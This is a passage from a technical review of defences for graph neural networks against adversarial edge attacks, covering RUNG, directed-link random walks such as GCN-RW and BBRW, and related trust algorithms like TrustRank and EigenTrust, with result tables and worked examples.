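MCP is awkward to minimise directly, so RUNG uses iteratively reweighted least squares. At each layer it replaces every edge's penalty with a squared penalty, wᵢⱼy² plus a constant. The weight is chosen so that the substitute touches the true penalty at the current difference and lies on or above it everywhere else. Any step that lowers the substitute energy then lowers the true energy at least as much. The resulting layer is

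fᵢ ← (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ fⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ) + λfᵢ⁰) / (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / dᵢ + λ), with wᵢⱼ = max(0, 1/yᵢⱼ − 1/γ).

The paper's appendix has half this weight, which is equivalent to doubling λ. With γ = 3, the value in the main experiments, a neighbour's weight is 1.67 at distance 0.5, 0.67 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 2, and 0 at distance 3 or more. The layer is a step of APPNP if every weight is 1, and it returns fᵢ⁰ if every weight is 0, so a node whose neighbours all look suspicious uses only its own features.

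As in APPNP, an MLP produces the starting representations, and ten of these layers then combine them. Keeping these stages separate matters. When Hou, Feng and colleagues put the same weights into a GCN, accuracy on Cora-ML with 40% of edges changed was 56.5%, compared with 65.1% for standard RUNG. A GCN transforms the representations between rounds of message passing, so two nodes that looked very different in one round may look alike in the next.

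### What the convergence theorem covers

Hou, Feng and colleagues prove that the energy never rises from one RUNG layer to the next. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same guarantee only if its steps are small enough, and the safe size depends on the graph and on weights that change at every layer. RUNG instead uses the denominator in the formula above, a rough measure of how sharply the energy curves at each node, to scale that node's step.

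The proof requires that an edge's weight never increase as its difference grows, a condition that MCP satisfies. (The printed theorem has this condition reversed, but the lemma behind it is correct.) Since the energy also can't fall below zero, its value must converge as layers are added, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it converges to the lowest possible value. Elastic GNN has a stronger result. Its energy has no local minima above the lowest value, and Liu and colleagues proved that its message passing converges to the minimum.

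Both theorems describe what happens on a given graph, clean or attacked. They do not bound how far an attacker can move a prediction by changing that graph, so neither is a certificate.

### Results under adaptive attack

Hou, Feng and colleagues largely followed the 2023 re-test by Mujkanovic and colleagues, and attacked each trained model directly with PGD. They chose the RUNG settings that gave the best robustness among those that lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. The table shows the percentage accuracy on target nodes in Cora-ML, with the attack budget given as a share of the target's degree. RUNG-ℓ1 has the same layers as RUNG but uses an ℓ1 penalty.

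| Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the bias argument, because the two models differ only in the penalty. RUNG-ℓ1 stays close to Soft Median up to the 50% budget. Beyond that, its accuracy drops sharply, while RUNG loses only a few more points.

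RUNG has less of an advantage over the MLP. It is 2.7 points ahead at the 20% budget, level at 50% and slightly behind at larger budgets, and these differences are all within a spread of 7 to 11 points. So for targets under heavy attack, the graph adds almost nothing to RUNG's accuracy, but it also does little harm. Without an attack, RUNG's accuracy stays well above the MLP's.

On Citeseer the ℓ1 version is better at small budgets, scoring 75.3% at a 20% budget and 73.3% at 50%, against 70.7% and 69.3% for RUNG. The two are equal at 100%, and at 200% RUNG leads by 61.3% to 26.0%. A threshold also discards some useful edges, and this loss seems to outweigh the benefit until the attacker has added a fair number of false ones. Hou, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that RUNG's improvement over other robust models is larger at large budgets.

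Global attacks show the same pattern. On Cora-ML, RUNG scored 78.9% and Soft Median 78.6% when 5% of edges were changed. When 40% were changed, RUNG scored 65.1%, about the same as the MLP's 65.0%, while Soft Median scored 58.1%. On ogbn-arxiv, attacked with PR-BCD, RUNG and Soft Median were level at a 1% budget, but at 10% RUNG scored 61.2% and Soft Median 50.1%. Poisoning Cora-ML gave nearly the same scores as evasion, so RUNG's results there don't depend on training on the clean graph.

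The best γ also depends on the attack budget. Smaller values prune more edges, and in global attacks on 20% or more of the edges, a value near 0.5 worked best. With that setting, RUNG's accuracy stayed above 70% even when the attack changed half or more of the edges. At budgets of 10% or less, such a low threshold reduces clean accuracy too much to be worthwhile. A defender who doesn't know the budget has to choose a compromise, such as the fixed γ = 3 used in the main experiments.

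The attacks may have been too weak, because an edge's weight stays at zero beyond the threshold and PGD then has little gradient to follow. Hou, Feng and colleagues also tried global attacks transferred from all the other models they compared, and each did less damage than the direct attack. With 40% of Cora-ML's edges changed, an attack transferred from a GCN left RUNG at 77.9%, compared with 65.1% under direct attack. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a gradient-free search such as EvA would be a more independent check.

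### A smaller lead in a later comparison

Hou, Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on RUNG, included it in their tests with protected out-links. RUNG scored 92.0% on clean Cora-ML, and 85.0%, 76.0% and 50.0% under adaptive attack at budgets of 25%, 50% and 100%. At the 100% budget, it was far below the MLP's 73.5%. RUNG led Soft Median by only 2 to 3 points at each budget, compared with 24 points at the 100% budget in the RUNG paper.

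On Citeseer, RUNG scored 55.0%, 37.0% and 30.0%, and fell below the MLP's 49.0% by the 50% budget. It was one percentage point behind Soft Median at the smallest budget and four ahead at the largest.

RUNG's result on Cora-ML, 20 points worse against an attacker with fewer options, is hard to explain. The settings may explain part of it. The later paper describes all its models as two-layer networks, and it lists the learning rate, weight decay and dropout as tuned for every method, but not γ. If "two-layer" includes the message passing, RUNG had two aggregation layers instead of ten, and its own paper found that accuracy improves with more layers. If γ was too large for the learned representations, few edges would have crossed the threshold and RUNG would have behaved like an ℓ1 model. That would fit its score of 50.0%, which is close to the 53.3% that RUNG-ℓ1 scored at the same budget in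 the original tests.

The two set-ups also differ in ways unrelated to RUNG. The MLP's accuracy on Citeseer is 69.3% in one and 49.0% in the other. A defence that falls back on a node's own features will do worse where those features are less informative.

Until someone runs both set-ups with the same code, the safest reading is that RUNG can stay robust at large attack budgets, but whether it does depends on its settings. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, RUNG did best on heterophilous graphs, but on homophilous graphs GNNGuard came first and GRAND second, mostly under transfer attacks.

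### False neighbours inside the threshold

An attacker who knows about the threshold can stay below it. Hou, Feng and colleagues compared the edges that adaptive attacks added against different models and found that attacks on RUNG joined nodes that differed much less. They take this as a sign that the defence works, since it denies the attacker the most damaging edges. The comparison also shows that the remaining attacks get through on edges between more similar nodes.

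Under MCP the nearest neighbours pull hardest, since the pull at distance y is 1 − y/γ. In the example with five genuine neighbours and γ = 1.5, suppose the attacker adds false neighbours of value −0.1, just across the boundary between the classes. Six are enough to move RUNG's estimate from 1 to −0.1 and to flip the median, but it takes 51 to push the plain average across the boundary. Real attackers can't always find nodes this close to the boundary, though Cora-ML has many candidates.

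Scaling by degree also makes an attacker's false edges between well-connected nodes harder to catch with a fixed threshold. RUNG compares fᵢ/√dᵢ with fⱼ/√dⱼ, so the same two representations count as more alike when their nodes have more edges. Suppose the threshold is 3 and two nodes have values 5 and −5. If each node has four edges, the scaled values differ by 5, which is above the threshold. If each has sixteen, they differ by only 2.5, and the edge between them keeps some weight.

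RUNG cannot counter the deletion of edges, and neither can GNNGuard's similarity test. With a budget of 100% of the target's degree, an attacker could delete every genuine edge and leave the target with only its own features. That would reduce RUNG's accuracy to roughly the MLP's without adding any false neighbours. In the experiments, though, almost all the changes were insertions.

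## Following only outgoing links: a random-walk defence that failed

GNNGuard, Soft Median and RUNG all assess neighbours by their representations, so an attacker can get past each of them with false neighbours whose representations are similar enough. The direction of an edge is a different kind of evidence because it shows which node created the link. Strangers can add in-links to a node but usually cannot change its out-links. For example, anyone can open an account and follow a celebrity, but changing whom the celebrity follows requires control of the celebrity's account.

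The same holds for citations. Any later paper can cite a published one, but the published paper's own reference list no longer changes. As Tong, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Directed Graph Convolutional Network*, making the adjacency matrix symmetric discards the direction of each citation. It also treats a spam citation to a paper the same as a reference that the paper's authors chose.

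The argument assumes that the attacker doesn't control the target. But a fraudster chooses where their own account sends payments, so its outgoing links are easier to fake than its incoming ones.

### TrustRank and EigenTrust

Search engines faced the same problem two decades ago. PageRank scores a web page by the pages that link to it, so spammers created many bogus pages that all linked to one target. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a defence based on approximate isolation, their term for the idea that good pages seldom link to bad ones, although bad pages often link to good ones.

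TrustRank begins with a small set of pages that a human expert has checked. It runs a random walk with restarts from the good ones, called seeds. The walk is like APPNP's, except that it follows only out-links and returns to a seed with probability 0.15 at each step. Pages that the walker visits often get high trust scores. A spam page can't raise its score by linking to good pages, because the walker can reach the spam page only by following a link to it.

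Gyöngyi and colleagues ran the method on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine, with 178 seeds. They divided the ranking into 20 buckets and checked a sample of sites by hand. The top five buckets contained virtually no spam, whereas almost 20% of the sampled sites in PageRank's second bucket were spam.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina presented in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), applies a similar idea to file sharing. Each user i rates the users it has downloaded from, and the method scales these ratings into weights cᵢⱼ that add up to 1. User i's trust in a stranger k is then

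tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ cⱼₖ,

which amounts to asking friends for their opinions and giving more weight to the friends i trusts more. Repeating the step brings in friends of friends, and a few users trusted from the outset keep groups of malicious users from inflating one another's scores. In a simulation where 40% of users were malicious and cooperated, the share of fake files among downloads fell from about 87% to about 10%.

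Both methods start from nodes someone has vouched for. A graph neural network has no such nodes, but it can start the walk at the target and classify the target by the nodes the walk reaches.

### An attack that cannot change the target's out-links

Most graph attacks flip both directions of an edge at once. That gives the attacker the power to change the target's out-links, and it leaves a defence no way to benefit from direction. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Directed Graph Neural Networks be Adversarially Robust?*, the first version of their paper on directed graphs, therefore defined the Restricted Directed Graph Attack. The altered adjacency matrix is

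A′ = A + (J − 2A) ⊙ (P ⊙ M),

where J is a matrix of ones and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Here Aᵢⱼ = 1 means that node i links to node j, so row i lists i's out-links. J − 2A is 1 where there is no link and −1 where there is one. Setting Pᵢⱼ to 1 therefore adds a missing link or removes an existing one, in that direction only.

The mask M contains the restriction:

Mᵢⱼ = 0 if i is a target, for every j, and Mᵢⱼ = 1 otherwise.

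The zeros cancel any change to a target's own row, but an attacker can still change any other row, including those of the nodes that the target links to.

The restriction makes no difference to GCN, which treats in-links and out-links alike. On Cora-ML, GCN's accuracy under attack was the same with and without the mask at every budget.

### Directed models that still count in-links

Several graph neural networks already use direction, but their designers wanted to extract more information from the graph, not to protect it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2021), in *MagNet*, represent each edge by a complex number, which has a magnitude and an angle (the phase):

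H(u, v) = ½(A(u, v) + A(v, u)) × exp(2πiq(A(u, v) − A(v, u))).

The first factor ignores direction, and the second encodes it as a phase whose size depends on q. At q = 0, the graph is effectively undirected. At q = 0.25, a link from u to v gives H(u, v) = i/2 and H(v, u) = −i/2. These entries have opposite signs but the same magnitude, so a false in-link has as much weight in the target's sum as a genuine out-link. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they consider the nodes that link to a given node as informative as the nodes it links to.

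Tong and colleagues' model, DGCN, combines three matrices. One is the ordinary symmetric adjacency matrix, which lets false in-links straight in. The second connects papers that a third paper cites together, with weight

Σₖ Aₖᵢ Aₖⱼ / Σᵥ Aₖᵥ for papers i and j.

This can multiply the damage. If a hostile paper cites four others and then adds a citation to the target, the target gains four more false neighbours, each with weight 0.2. The third matrix connects papers with a reference in common, so a hostile paper can become the target's neighbour by citing something that the target cites.

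DiGCN, a later model by most of the same researchers, builds a random-walk matrix from the out-links but averages it with its transpose, which adds the in-links back in.

Hou and colleagues attacked these models on Cora-ML with edges computed to attack a GCN. The table gives accuracy on the target nodes in per cent. Each target's out-links were protected, and the attack budget is a share of the target's total number of links, incoming and outgoing.

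| Model | Clean | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| GCN | 89.5 | 66.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 |
| DiGCN | 85.0 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 29.0 |
| DGCN | 89.5 | 76.5 | 54.5 | 38.0 |
| MagNet, q = 0 | 88.5 | 70.5 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| MagNet, q > 0 | 69.5 | 65.0 | 59.5 | 54.0 |

At the 100% budget, all of them score far below the MLP. MagNet does best at 54.0%, but the version that reached this score was less accurate than the MLP even before the attack. In the 2026 revision, Hou and colleagues list MagNet only once, with 88.5% on the clean graph and 54.0% at the 100% budget. That row matches the better of the two versions at each budget, so it makes MagNet look stronger than either version was.

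Protecting the out-links helped these models unevenly. DGCN scored 76.5% with the protection and 49.0% without it at the 25% budget, but 38.0% and 33.5% at the 100% budget. At the 50% budget, MagNet with q > 0 did slightly worse with the protection than without it. All these figures come from transfer attacks, because Hou and colleagues found no simple way to compute gradients through the three models.

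### The one-way walk

To keep false in-links out entirely, Hou and colleagues replaced the symmetric matrix in GCN and APPNP with a walk along out-links:

X⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = D⁻¹A X⁽ˡ⁾,

where D is the diagonal matrix of out-degrees. Each node takes the plain average of the nodes it links to. A false link from node u to the target changes u's row of A but not the target's row, so it can affect the target only if the target's own out-links eventually lead to u.

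The models with this change are GCN-RW and APPNP-RW. For comparison, Hou and colleagues built versions that follow only in-links. The table below gives accuracy in per cent on Cora-ML with protected out-links. The first number in each cell is accuracy under transfer attack, and the second is accuracy under adaptive attack. The figures for plain APPNP are from the 2026 revision.

| Model | Clean | 25% | 50% | 100% |
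|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.5 | 66.0 / 66.0 | 40.5 / 40.5 | 12.0 / 12.0 |
| GCN-RW | 86.5 | 86.5 / 52.0 | 86.5 / 28.0 | 86.5 / 10.5 |
| GCN, in-links only | 78.0 | 27.0 / 19.0 | 12.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| APPNP | 90.5 | 81.5 / 80.5 | 66.5 / 66.0 | 44.0 / 43.5 |
| APPNP-RW | 85.5 | 85.5 / 30.0 | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.0 / 11.5 |
| APPNP, in-links only | 78.5 | 30.0 / 18.5 | 17.5 / 2.0 | 9.5 / 0.0 |

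Under transfer attack, GCN-RW stays at 86.5% at every budget. APPNP-RW loses half a percentage point at the largest budget, or one target out of 200. On these scores alone, GCN-RW would be a better defence at the 100% budget than GNNGuard (75.0%), RUNG (52.0%) or Soft Median (48.5%).

The adaptive attack reverses that ranking. GCN-RW drops to 52.0% at the 25% budget and 10.5% at 100%, while Soft Median still scores 47.5% at 100%. Both one-way models also do worse than the undefended models they came from, by 14 points for GCN at the 25% budget and by about 50 points for APPNP at both 25% and 50%.

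The one-way walk also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Over all test papers, GCN scored 81.8% on the clean graph, GCN-RW 75.9%, the in-link version 70.8% and the MLP 64.6%. Both kinds of link therefore help, and out-links seem to help more. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that out-links are more reliable, but the result shows how informative genuine links are, not how hard it is to fake links.

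### Attacking the nodes that the target trusts

Hou and colleagues examined which links an attacker changed with a budget of 50%. Against the plain GCN, 96.32% of the changes were to the target's in-links. The one-way walk ignores those links, so a transfer attack from GCN hardly tests it. When the attack was designed against GCN-RW itself, 65.55% of the changes were to the out-links of the target's neighbours.

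Ignoring self-edges, suppose the target links to four neighbours, and each neighbour's only out-link goes to a node of value 1. After one step of the walk each neighbour has the value 1, and after two steps so does the target. The attacker could add a thousand in-links to the target without changing its value.

Now the attacker adds out-links from the neighbours to nodes of value −1. A neighbour with m false out-links takes the value

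(1 − m)/(1 + m),

which is 0 for one false link and −0.33 for two. With five false links, split 2, 1, 1 and 1 among the neighbours, the target's value becomes (−0.33 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4, or about −0.08. The prediction flips at the fifth link, exactly as it did when the attacker could link the target directly to hostile nodes and the model took a plain average.

The attacker has to spread the links out, because the first false link at a neighbour lowers its value by 1 and the second by only a third. Putting all five at one neighbour would leave the target at 0.58. The attacker can do more damage by also deleting a link. Replacing one neighbour's genuine link with a false one and adding one false link to each of the other three also takes five changes, and it brings the target to −0.25.

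This example gives the one-way walk and the plain average the same robustness, but in the experiments the walk did worse. One likely reason is that the budget depends on the target's total degree, while the walk uses only its out-links. Suppose the target also has six in-links, so a 100% budget allows ten changes. Against a plain average over all ten neighbours, ten insertions produce only a tie. Against the walk, the attacker can bring the target's value to −0.42 by making all ten changes to the out-links of four neighbours, because the walk ignores the genuine neighbours on the in-links that would have diluted the attack.

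APPNP-RW also makes it harder for a walk to recover from a false link. With a restart probability of 0.1, 0.9² = 81% of the final score comes from nodes two or more steps away, and every walk to those nodes passes through links that the attacker may change. In an undirected graph, a walker that crosses a false edge can step back. A walker that can follow only out-links usually can't, particularly in a citation graph, where out-links lead to ever older papers. After one false citation, it is likely to stay in the literature of the wrong topic, which probably explains much of the drop from 80.5% for APPNP to 30.0% for APPNP-RW at the 25% budget.

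A false link at a neighbour can also affect more than one node, because a false out-link from a widely cited paper enters the two-step average of every paper that cites it. A false in-link to the target affects mainly the target.

### Trust at two removes

Trust research in 2003 and 2004 had already dealt with this weakness. Gyöngyi and colleagues knew that good pages sometimes link to bad ones, because spammers post links on unmoderated message boards or build a "honey pot", a set of useful pages with hidden links to spam. In their small example web, every page within two links of the good seeds is good, but a third of the pages three links away are bad. TrustRank therefore reduces trust at every step. GCN-RW has no comparable discount, since D⁻¹A passes on a neighbour's average at full strength, regardless of its source.

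Kamvar and colleagues simulated attackers who exploit trust in this way. One group of malicious users, the "spies", shared only genuine files and used the reputation they earned to vouch for a second group that shared only fakes. For about 500 genuine uploads, the attackers got around 5,000 downloads of fake files, twice as many as when malicious users mixed genuine and fake files themselves. Kamvar and colleagues expected attackers to prefer this strategy against a network based on trust.

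The seriousness of GCN-RW's weakness depends on how many neighbours an attacker can reach. The restricted attack can't alter the target's out-links, on the grounds that they are hard to change, but a neighbour's out-links are often just as hard to change. In a citation graph, the attacker would have to alter the reference lists of several published papers. In the example, an attacker who only adds links and controls one of the four neighbours can't push the target's value below 0.5. With two neighbours the value stays just above zero, and it takes three to flip the prediction. The adaptive scores therefore apply to an attacker with access to any neighbour, which is more plausible where accounts are easy to hijack or where a target can be tricked into following a spy.

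If the neighbours' out-links were protected as well, no change to the edges could alter a trained two-layer GCN-RW's prediction for the target, because that prediction depends only on nodes within two steps. The same protection would help APPNP-RW much less, because 73% of its score comes from nodes at least three steps away. A defender can seldom protect that much of the graph, so Hou and colleagues instead gave some weight back to the in-links.

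## The biased random walk: weighting outgoing and incoming links differently

The one-way walk failed because it ignored in-links and gave full weight to the out-links of the target's neighbours. Hou and colleagues replaced it with the Biased Bidirectional Random Walk (BBRW), which follows links in both directions but gives out-links more weight, in a ratio set by the bias weight β. Raising β makes false in-links to the target less harmful but false out-links from its neighbours more harmful, so the best value depends on which of these an attacker can add.

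### The formula

BBRW mixes the adjacency matrix with its transpose and divides each row by its sum:

A_β = βA + (1 − β)Aᵀ, and Ã_β = D_β⁻¹A_β,

where the diagonal matrix D_β holds the row sums of A_β. If node i links to node j but j doesn't link back, then before the division j has weight β in i's average and i has weight 1 − β in j's. If each links to the other, both weights are 1.

At β = 1, this is the one-way walk along out-links, and at β = 0 it follows only in-links. At β = 0.5, direction makes no difference, and the walk is an ordinary undirected one in which two-way links count double. Hou and colleagues recommend a value between 0.5 and 1, but suggest one below 0.5 where in-links are more reliable. A lower value might suit a payment network in which the target is a suspected fraudster who controls their own outgoing payments.

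Existing models need little change to use the new matrix. In GCN and APPNP, Ã_β replaces Â in every round of message passing, and in Soft Median its entries can be the edge weights. A_β has non-zero entries in the same places as the symmetric adjacency matrix, so a round of message passing takes the same order of time and memory as before. The main extra work is choosing β. Hou and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

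BBRW also changes GCN's normalisation. It divides only by the receiving node's total, so low-degree hostile neighbours no longer get the extra weight they have in GCN. Some of the difference between GCN and GCN with BBRW may therefore come from the new normalisation rather than from the treatment of link direction. A run at β = 0.5 would help to separate the two effects.

### Five false in-links

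Suppose the target links to four genuine neighbours of value 1, and the attacker adds in-links from five nodes of value −1. With equal weights the average is −0.11, so the prediction flips. At β = 0.8, each genuine neighbour has weight 0.8 and each false one 0.2, so the target's value is

(4 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) = 2.2/4.2, or about 0.52.

The attacker now needs 17 false in-links instead of five. Soft Median also benefits because the genuine neighbours keep most of the total weight. At a temperature of 1, it gives 0.92 with these weights and −0.80 without them.

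The attacker can instead give the target's neighbours new out-links, as in the attack that defeated the one-way walk. Suppose again that each neighbour has one genuine out-link, to a node of value 1. The table shows how many links of each kind an attacker needs to flip the prediction in a two-step walk, assuming that the attacker only adds links and that the false in-neighbours still have the value −1 after the first step.

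| β | Value with five false in-links | False in-links needed | False out-links at neighbours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 17 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 37 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | no number is enough | 5 |

An attacker will choose whichever route needs fewer links. Of these values of β, 0.7 is the best for the defender because it forces the attacker to add seven links. The last column falls as β rises partly because a walker at a neighbour becomes less likely to step back to the target, whose own value is 1.

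The best β also depends on how well connected the neighbours are. If each had four genuine out-links instead of one, false out-links would be diluted, and at β = 0.8 the attacker would need 18 of them instead of six. An attack using false in-links would then need slightly fewer.

### In-links in bulk

BBRW gives each in-link less weight than an out-link but doesn't limit the total influence of in-links. At β = 0.8, four in-links have the same weight as one out-link. If an account follows ten others, 41 hostile followers are enough to outweigh them, and someone who creates fake accounts in bulk can easily supply that many. Leaving aside self-edges, β gives no protection to a node with no out-links, because all of its neighbours have weight 1 − β and dividing by the row sum cancels that factor.

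A model could avoid this by averaging each direction separately and then mixing the two averages. *Edge Directionality Improves Learning on Heterophilic Graphs* (Rossi, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework of this general kind, Dir-GNN, which combines incoming and outgoing messages separately and can weight one direction more than the other. With plain averages and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the target in the example would have a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 however many false in-links the attacker added. But the first false in-link would be enough to lower the value to 0.6, whereas BBRW would still give 0.88. Separate averages give a higher value than BBRW only from the fifth false in-link onwards.

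Dir-GNN is designed to improve accuracy rather than to defend against attacks, and it helps mainly on heterophilous graphs. But Rossi and colleagues also measured how often each kind of link joins nodes of the same class in clean graphs, which is relevant to BBRW. On Cora-ML, the average share of same-class neighbours was 80.8% for out-links and 83.3% for in-links. The shares were 95.4% and 95.9% on a version of Citeseer, and 63.2% and 67.5% on ogbn-arxiv.

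So an individual out-link in these graphs is no more informative than an in-link. The in-link version of GCN was less accurate than the out-link version in Hou and colleagues' tests, but that may be because many papers have never been cited and so have no in-links to learn from. The case for a β above 0.5 therefore depends on in-links being easier to fake.

### Deriving a value for β

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Hou and colleagues derive a recommended β by comparing two attacks that each add one link. In the direct attack, a hostile node x₂ links to the target t. In the indirect attack, t already links to a neighbour z, and the attack adds a link from z to a hostile node x₁.

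They measure each attack by its influence, which is how much the target's final representation changes when the hostile node's features change. For a two-layer network, they take this to be the hostile node's entry in the target's row of Ã_β², which is the probability that a two-step walk from the target ends at that node.

The indirect route takes two steps along out-links, so its influence is

β/D(t) × β/D(z),

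where D(i) is the row sum of A_β for node i. The direct route is only one step long, so a two-step walk can use it only by staying in place for the other step. The calculation therefore needs self-edges, which have weight 1. The walker can wait at the target and then move, or move and then wait at x₂:

1/D(t) × (1 − β)/D(t) + (1 − β)/D(t) × 1/D(x₂).

Both expressions contain the factor 1/D(t), which cancels in the comparison. Multiplying what remains by D(z) gives

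β² for the indirect attack and 2k(1 − β) for the direct attack,

where k = ½ D(z) × (1/D(t) + 1/D(x₂)).

The number k compares the neighbour's degree with those of the target and the hostile node. If all three are equal, k is 1. (Strictly, k is D(z) divided by the harmonic mean of the other two.)

As β rises, β² grows and 2k(1 − β) shrinks. The defender wants the larger of the two to be as small as possible, which happens where they are equal. Setting β² = 2k(1 − β) and solving the quadratic equation gives

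β* = √(k² + 2k) − k.

At k = 1, this is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. (The last line of the published proof has k(1 − β) where it should have 2k(1 − β). Solving the printed version would give 0.62, but the stated formula for β* is correct.)

If the neighbour has many links, k is large and β* approaches 1, because one more out-link at that neighbour has little effect. If k is below a quarter, β* falls below 0.5, and the formula gives more weight to in-links.

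Hou and colleagues sampled 10,000 triplets of t, x₂ and z from Cora-ML and computed β* for each. The median was 0.79, and the middle 80% of values lay between 0.68 and 0.92. The median corresponds to a k of about 1.5, so the neighbour typically had more links than the other two nodes. This is expected, because a paper with many links is a neighbour of many others and so is more likely to be sampled as z.

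### How far the derivation can be trusted

In the experiments, the best β was about 0.8 on Cora-ML and between 0.7 and 0.8 on Citeseer. Hou and colleagues take the agreement with the median as support for their analysis, but it is weak support. They tuned β in steps of 0.1, and the range from 0.68 to 0.92 includes three of the four values they could have chosen between 0.5 and 1. The 2023 version of the paper also reported best values of 0.7 and 0.8 but contained no theorem, so the derivation explains a result that was already known.

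The most technical of the derivation's several gaps is that it treats k as a constant, although the row sums in k depend on β. Suppose z has two out-links and 20 in-links, t has four of each, and x₂ has two of each. With a self-edge at every node, D(z) is 12 at β = 0.5 but only 3 at β = 1. Using the row sums at β = 0.5 gives a β* of 0.88, while using those at β = 1 gives 0.70. The value consistent with its own row sums is about 0.81, which the formula gives only if the calculation is repeated until β stops changing. A new link also changes the row sums of the nodes it joins.

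A more practical problem is that attackers don't choose nodes at random. Suppose D(t) is 4 and D(x₂) is 2, and the target links to two neighbours with row sums of 4 and 2. The formula gives β* = 0.79 for the better-connected neighbour and 0.69 for the other. An attacker would go through the neighbour with fewer links, so 0.69 is the relevant value for this target. At β = 0.8, the indirect attack has about a third more influence than at the optimum. Other targets need higher values, but BBRW uses one β for the whole graph, so the median is a compromise between typical nodes and doesn't protect the most vulnerable ones.

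Comparing single links also leaves out how attacks combine. An attacker with a large budget can spread links over several neighbours or mix both kinds of attack. Attackers can also delete genuine links. In the example with one genuine out-link per neighbour, allowing a deletion reduces the changes needed at β = 0.8 from six to five.

Influence also does not measure the risk of misclassification, because a new neighbour from the target's own class has as much influence as a hostile one with the same links but makes the prediction safer. The two-step calculation suits a two-layer GCN but not APPNP, which takes ten steps. It does not describe Soft Median either, because there a neighbour's influence also depends on how far its representation lies from the others.

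The recommended value of β depends mainly on what the attacker can change. An attacker who controls only fake accounts can link them to the target or to its neighbours. A link to a neighbour has an influence proportional to β(1 − β), and a link to the target has an influence proportional to 1 − β, so neither has any influence at β = 1. A lower value is safer only if the attacker controls the neighbours' out-links. If those are as hard to change as the target's own, as in a citation graph, the analysis would favour the one-way walk. The remaining reason to count in-links would then be accuracy on the clean graph, which on Cora-ML was stable for β between 0.2 and 0.8 and lower at 0 and 1.

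### A walk guided by features and structure

Other researchers have used random walks in graph neural networks for different reasons. *Graph Neural Networks with Feature and Structure Aware Random Walk* (Zhuo, Yu and Tan, 2021) presents DiglacianGCN, a model for heterophilous graphs. Its walker can follow an out-link or jump to a node with similar features.

Finding the most similar nodes exactly requires comparing every pair. Zhuo and colleagues instead compare each node's features with one reference vector, sort the nodes by that similarity, and join those close together in the order. This is much faster but only approximate, since two quite different nodes can be equally similar to the reference vector.

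The model then works out how often a long walk visits each node, and uses these frequencies to build a symmetric matrix. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of stepping from i to j and πᵢ is the share of time the walker spends at i, the weight between two different nodes is

½ (√(πᵢ/πⱼ) Pᵢⱼ + √(πⱼ/πᵢ) Pⱼᵢ).

A false in-link from j to i therefore still counts, through the second term, but it counts for less if the walker seldom visits j. This could weaken link spam from obscure accounts. But each layer also includes an ordinary undirected average, in which false in-links have the same weight as any other link. The model learns during training how to balance this average against the random-walk weighting. If the training graph is clean, the model learns the balance that helps accuracy on that graph, and training doesn't reward it for favouring links that are hard to fake.

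A second version weights nodes by commute time, the expected number of steps to reach a node and return. A walker can get from an ordinary user to a celebrity in one step but may take a long time to get back, so the two count as distant.

Zhuo and colleagues tested robustness only against Metattack, with up to 25% of edges changed. On Cora-ML, DiglacianGCN did best when 10% to 20% of edges were changed. On Citeseer, it tied with APPNP for the lead at 5% to 15%, but other models did better when more edges were changed. On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph of Wikipedia pages, the commute-time version led by more than 10% when 15% of edges were changed. The comparison included no model designed as a defence. Metattack was designed for undirected graphs and the attacks weren't adaptive, so the results don't show how the model would handle false in-links.

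### Subtracting nodes chosen by a walk

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *RW-NSGCN*, use random walks to choose nodes that the target should *not* resemble. For each node, the model collects others a few steps away and scores them in two ways. A walk with restarts measures how closely each one is connected to the node, and PageRank measures its importance in the whole graph. From the highest-scoring candidates, the model draws a varied sample and subtracts their combined features from those of the ordinary neighbours:

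x = x_pos − λ x_neg.

Here x_pos is the output of a normal GCN layer, x_neg is the same kind of output for the sampled nodes, and λ sets how much to subtract. The subtraction keeps representations from becoming too similar in deep networks. It doesn't reduce the weight of a false edge, because the neighbour it adds still enters x_pos as it would in a GCN. An attacker may also be able to exploit the subtraction by deleting a genuine edge. If the former neighbour is then two steps away, it becomes a candidate for subtraction, and its close connection to the target gives it a high score.

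The robustness tests, run on parts of PubMed, either removed important edges or randomly changed edge weights. RW-NSGCN scored about 88% in both. SDGCN, an earlier model that also subtracts sampled nodes, was about three points behind in one test and at most 0.2 points behind in the other, while GCN scored 72% and 78%. Neither test added false edges or used an attack that searched for the most damaging changes, let alone an adaptive one.

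The GCN baseline in the accuracy tests on clean graphs was also weak. He et al. compared four-layer models, and their GCN scored 61.7% on Cora, against 79.7% for RW-NSGCN. Kipf and Welling's original two-layer GCN scored 81.5% on Cora, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

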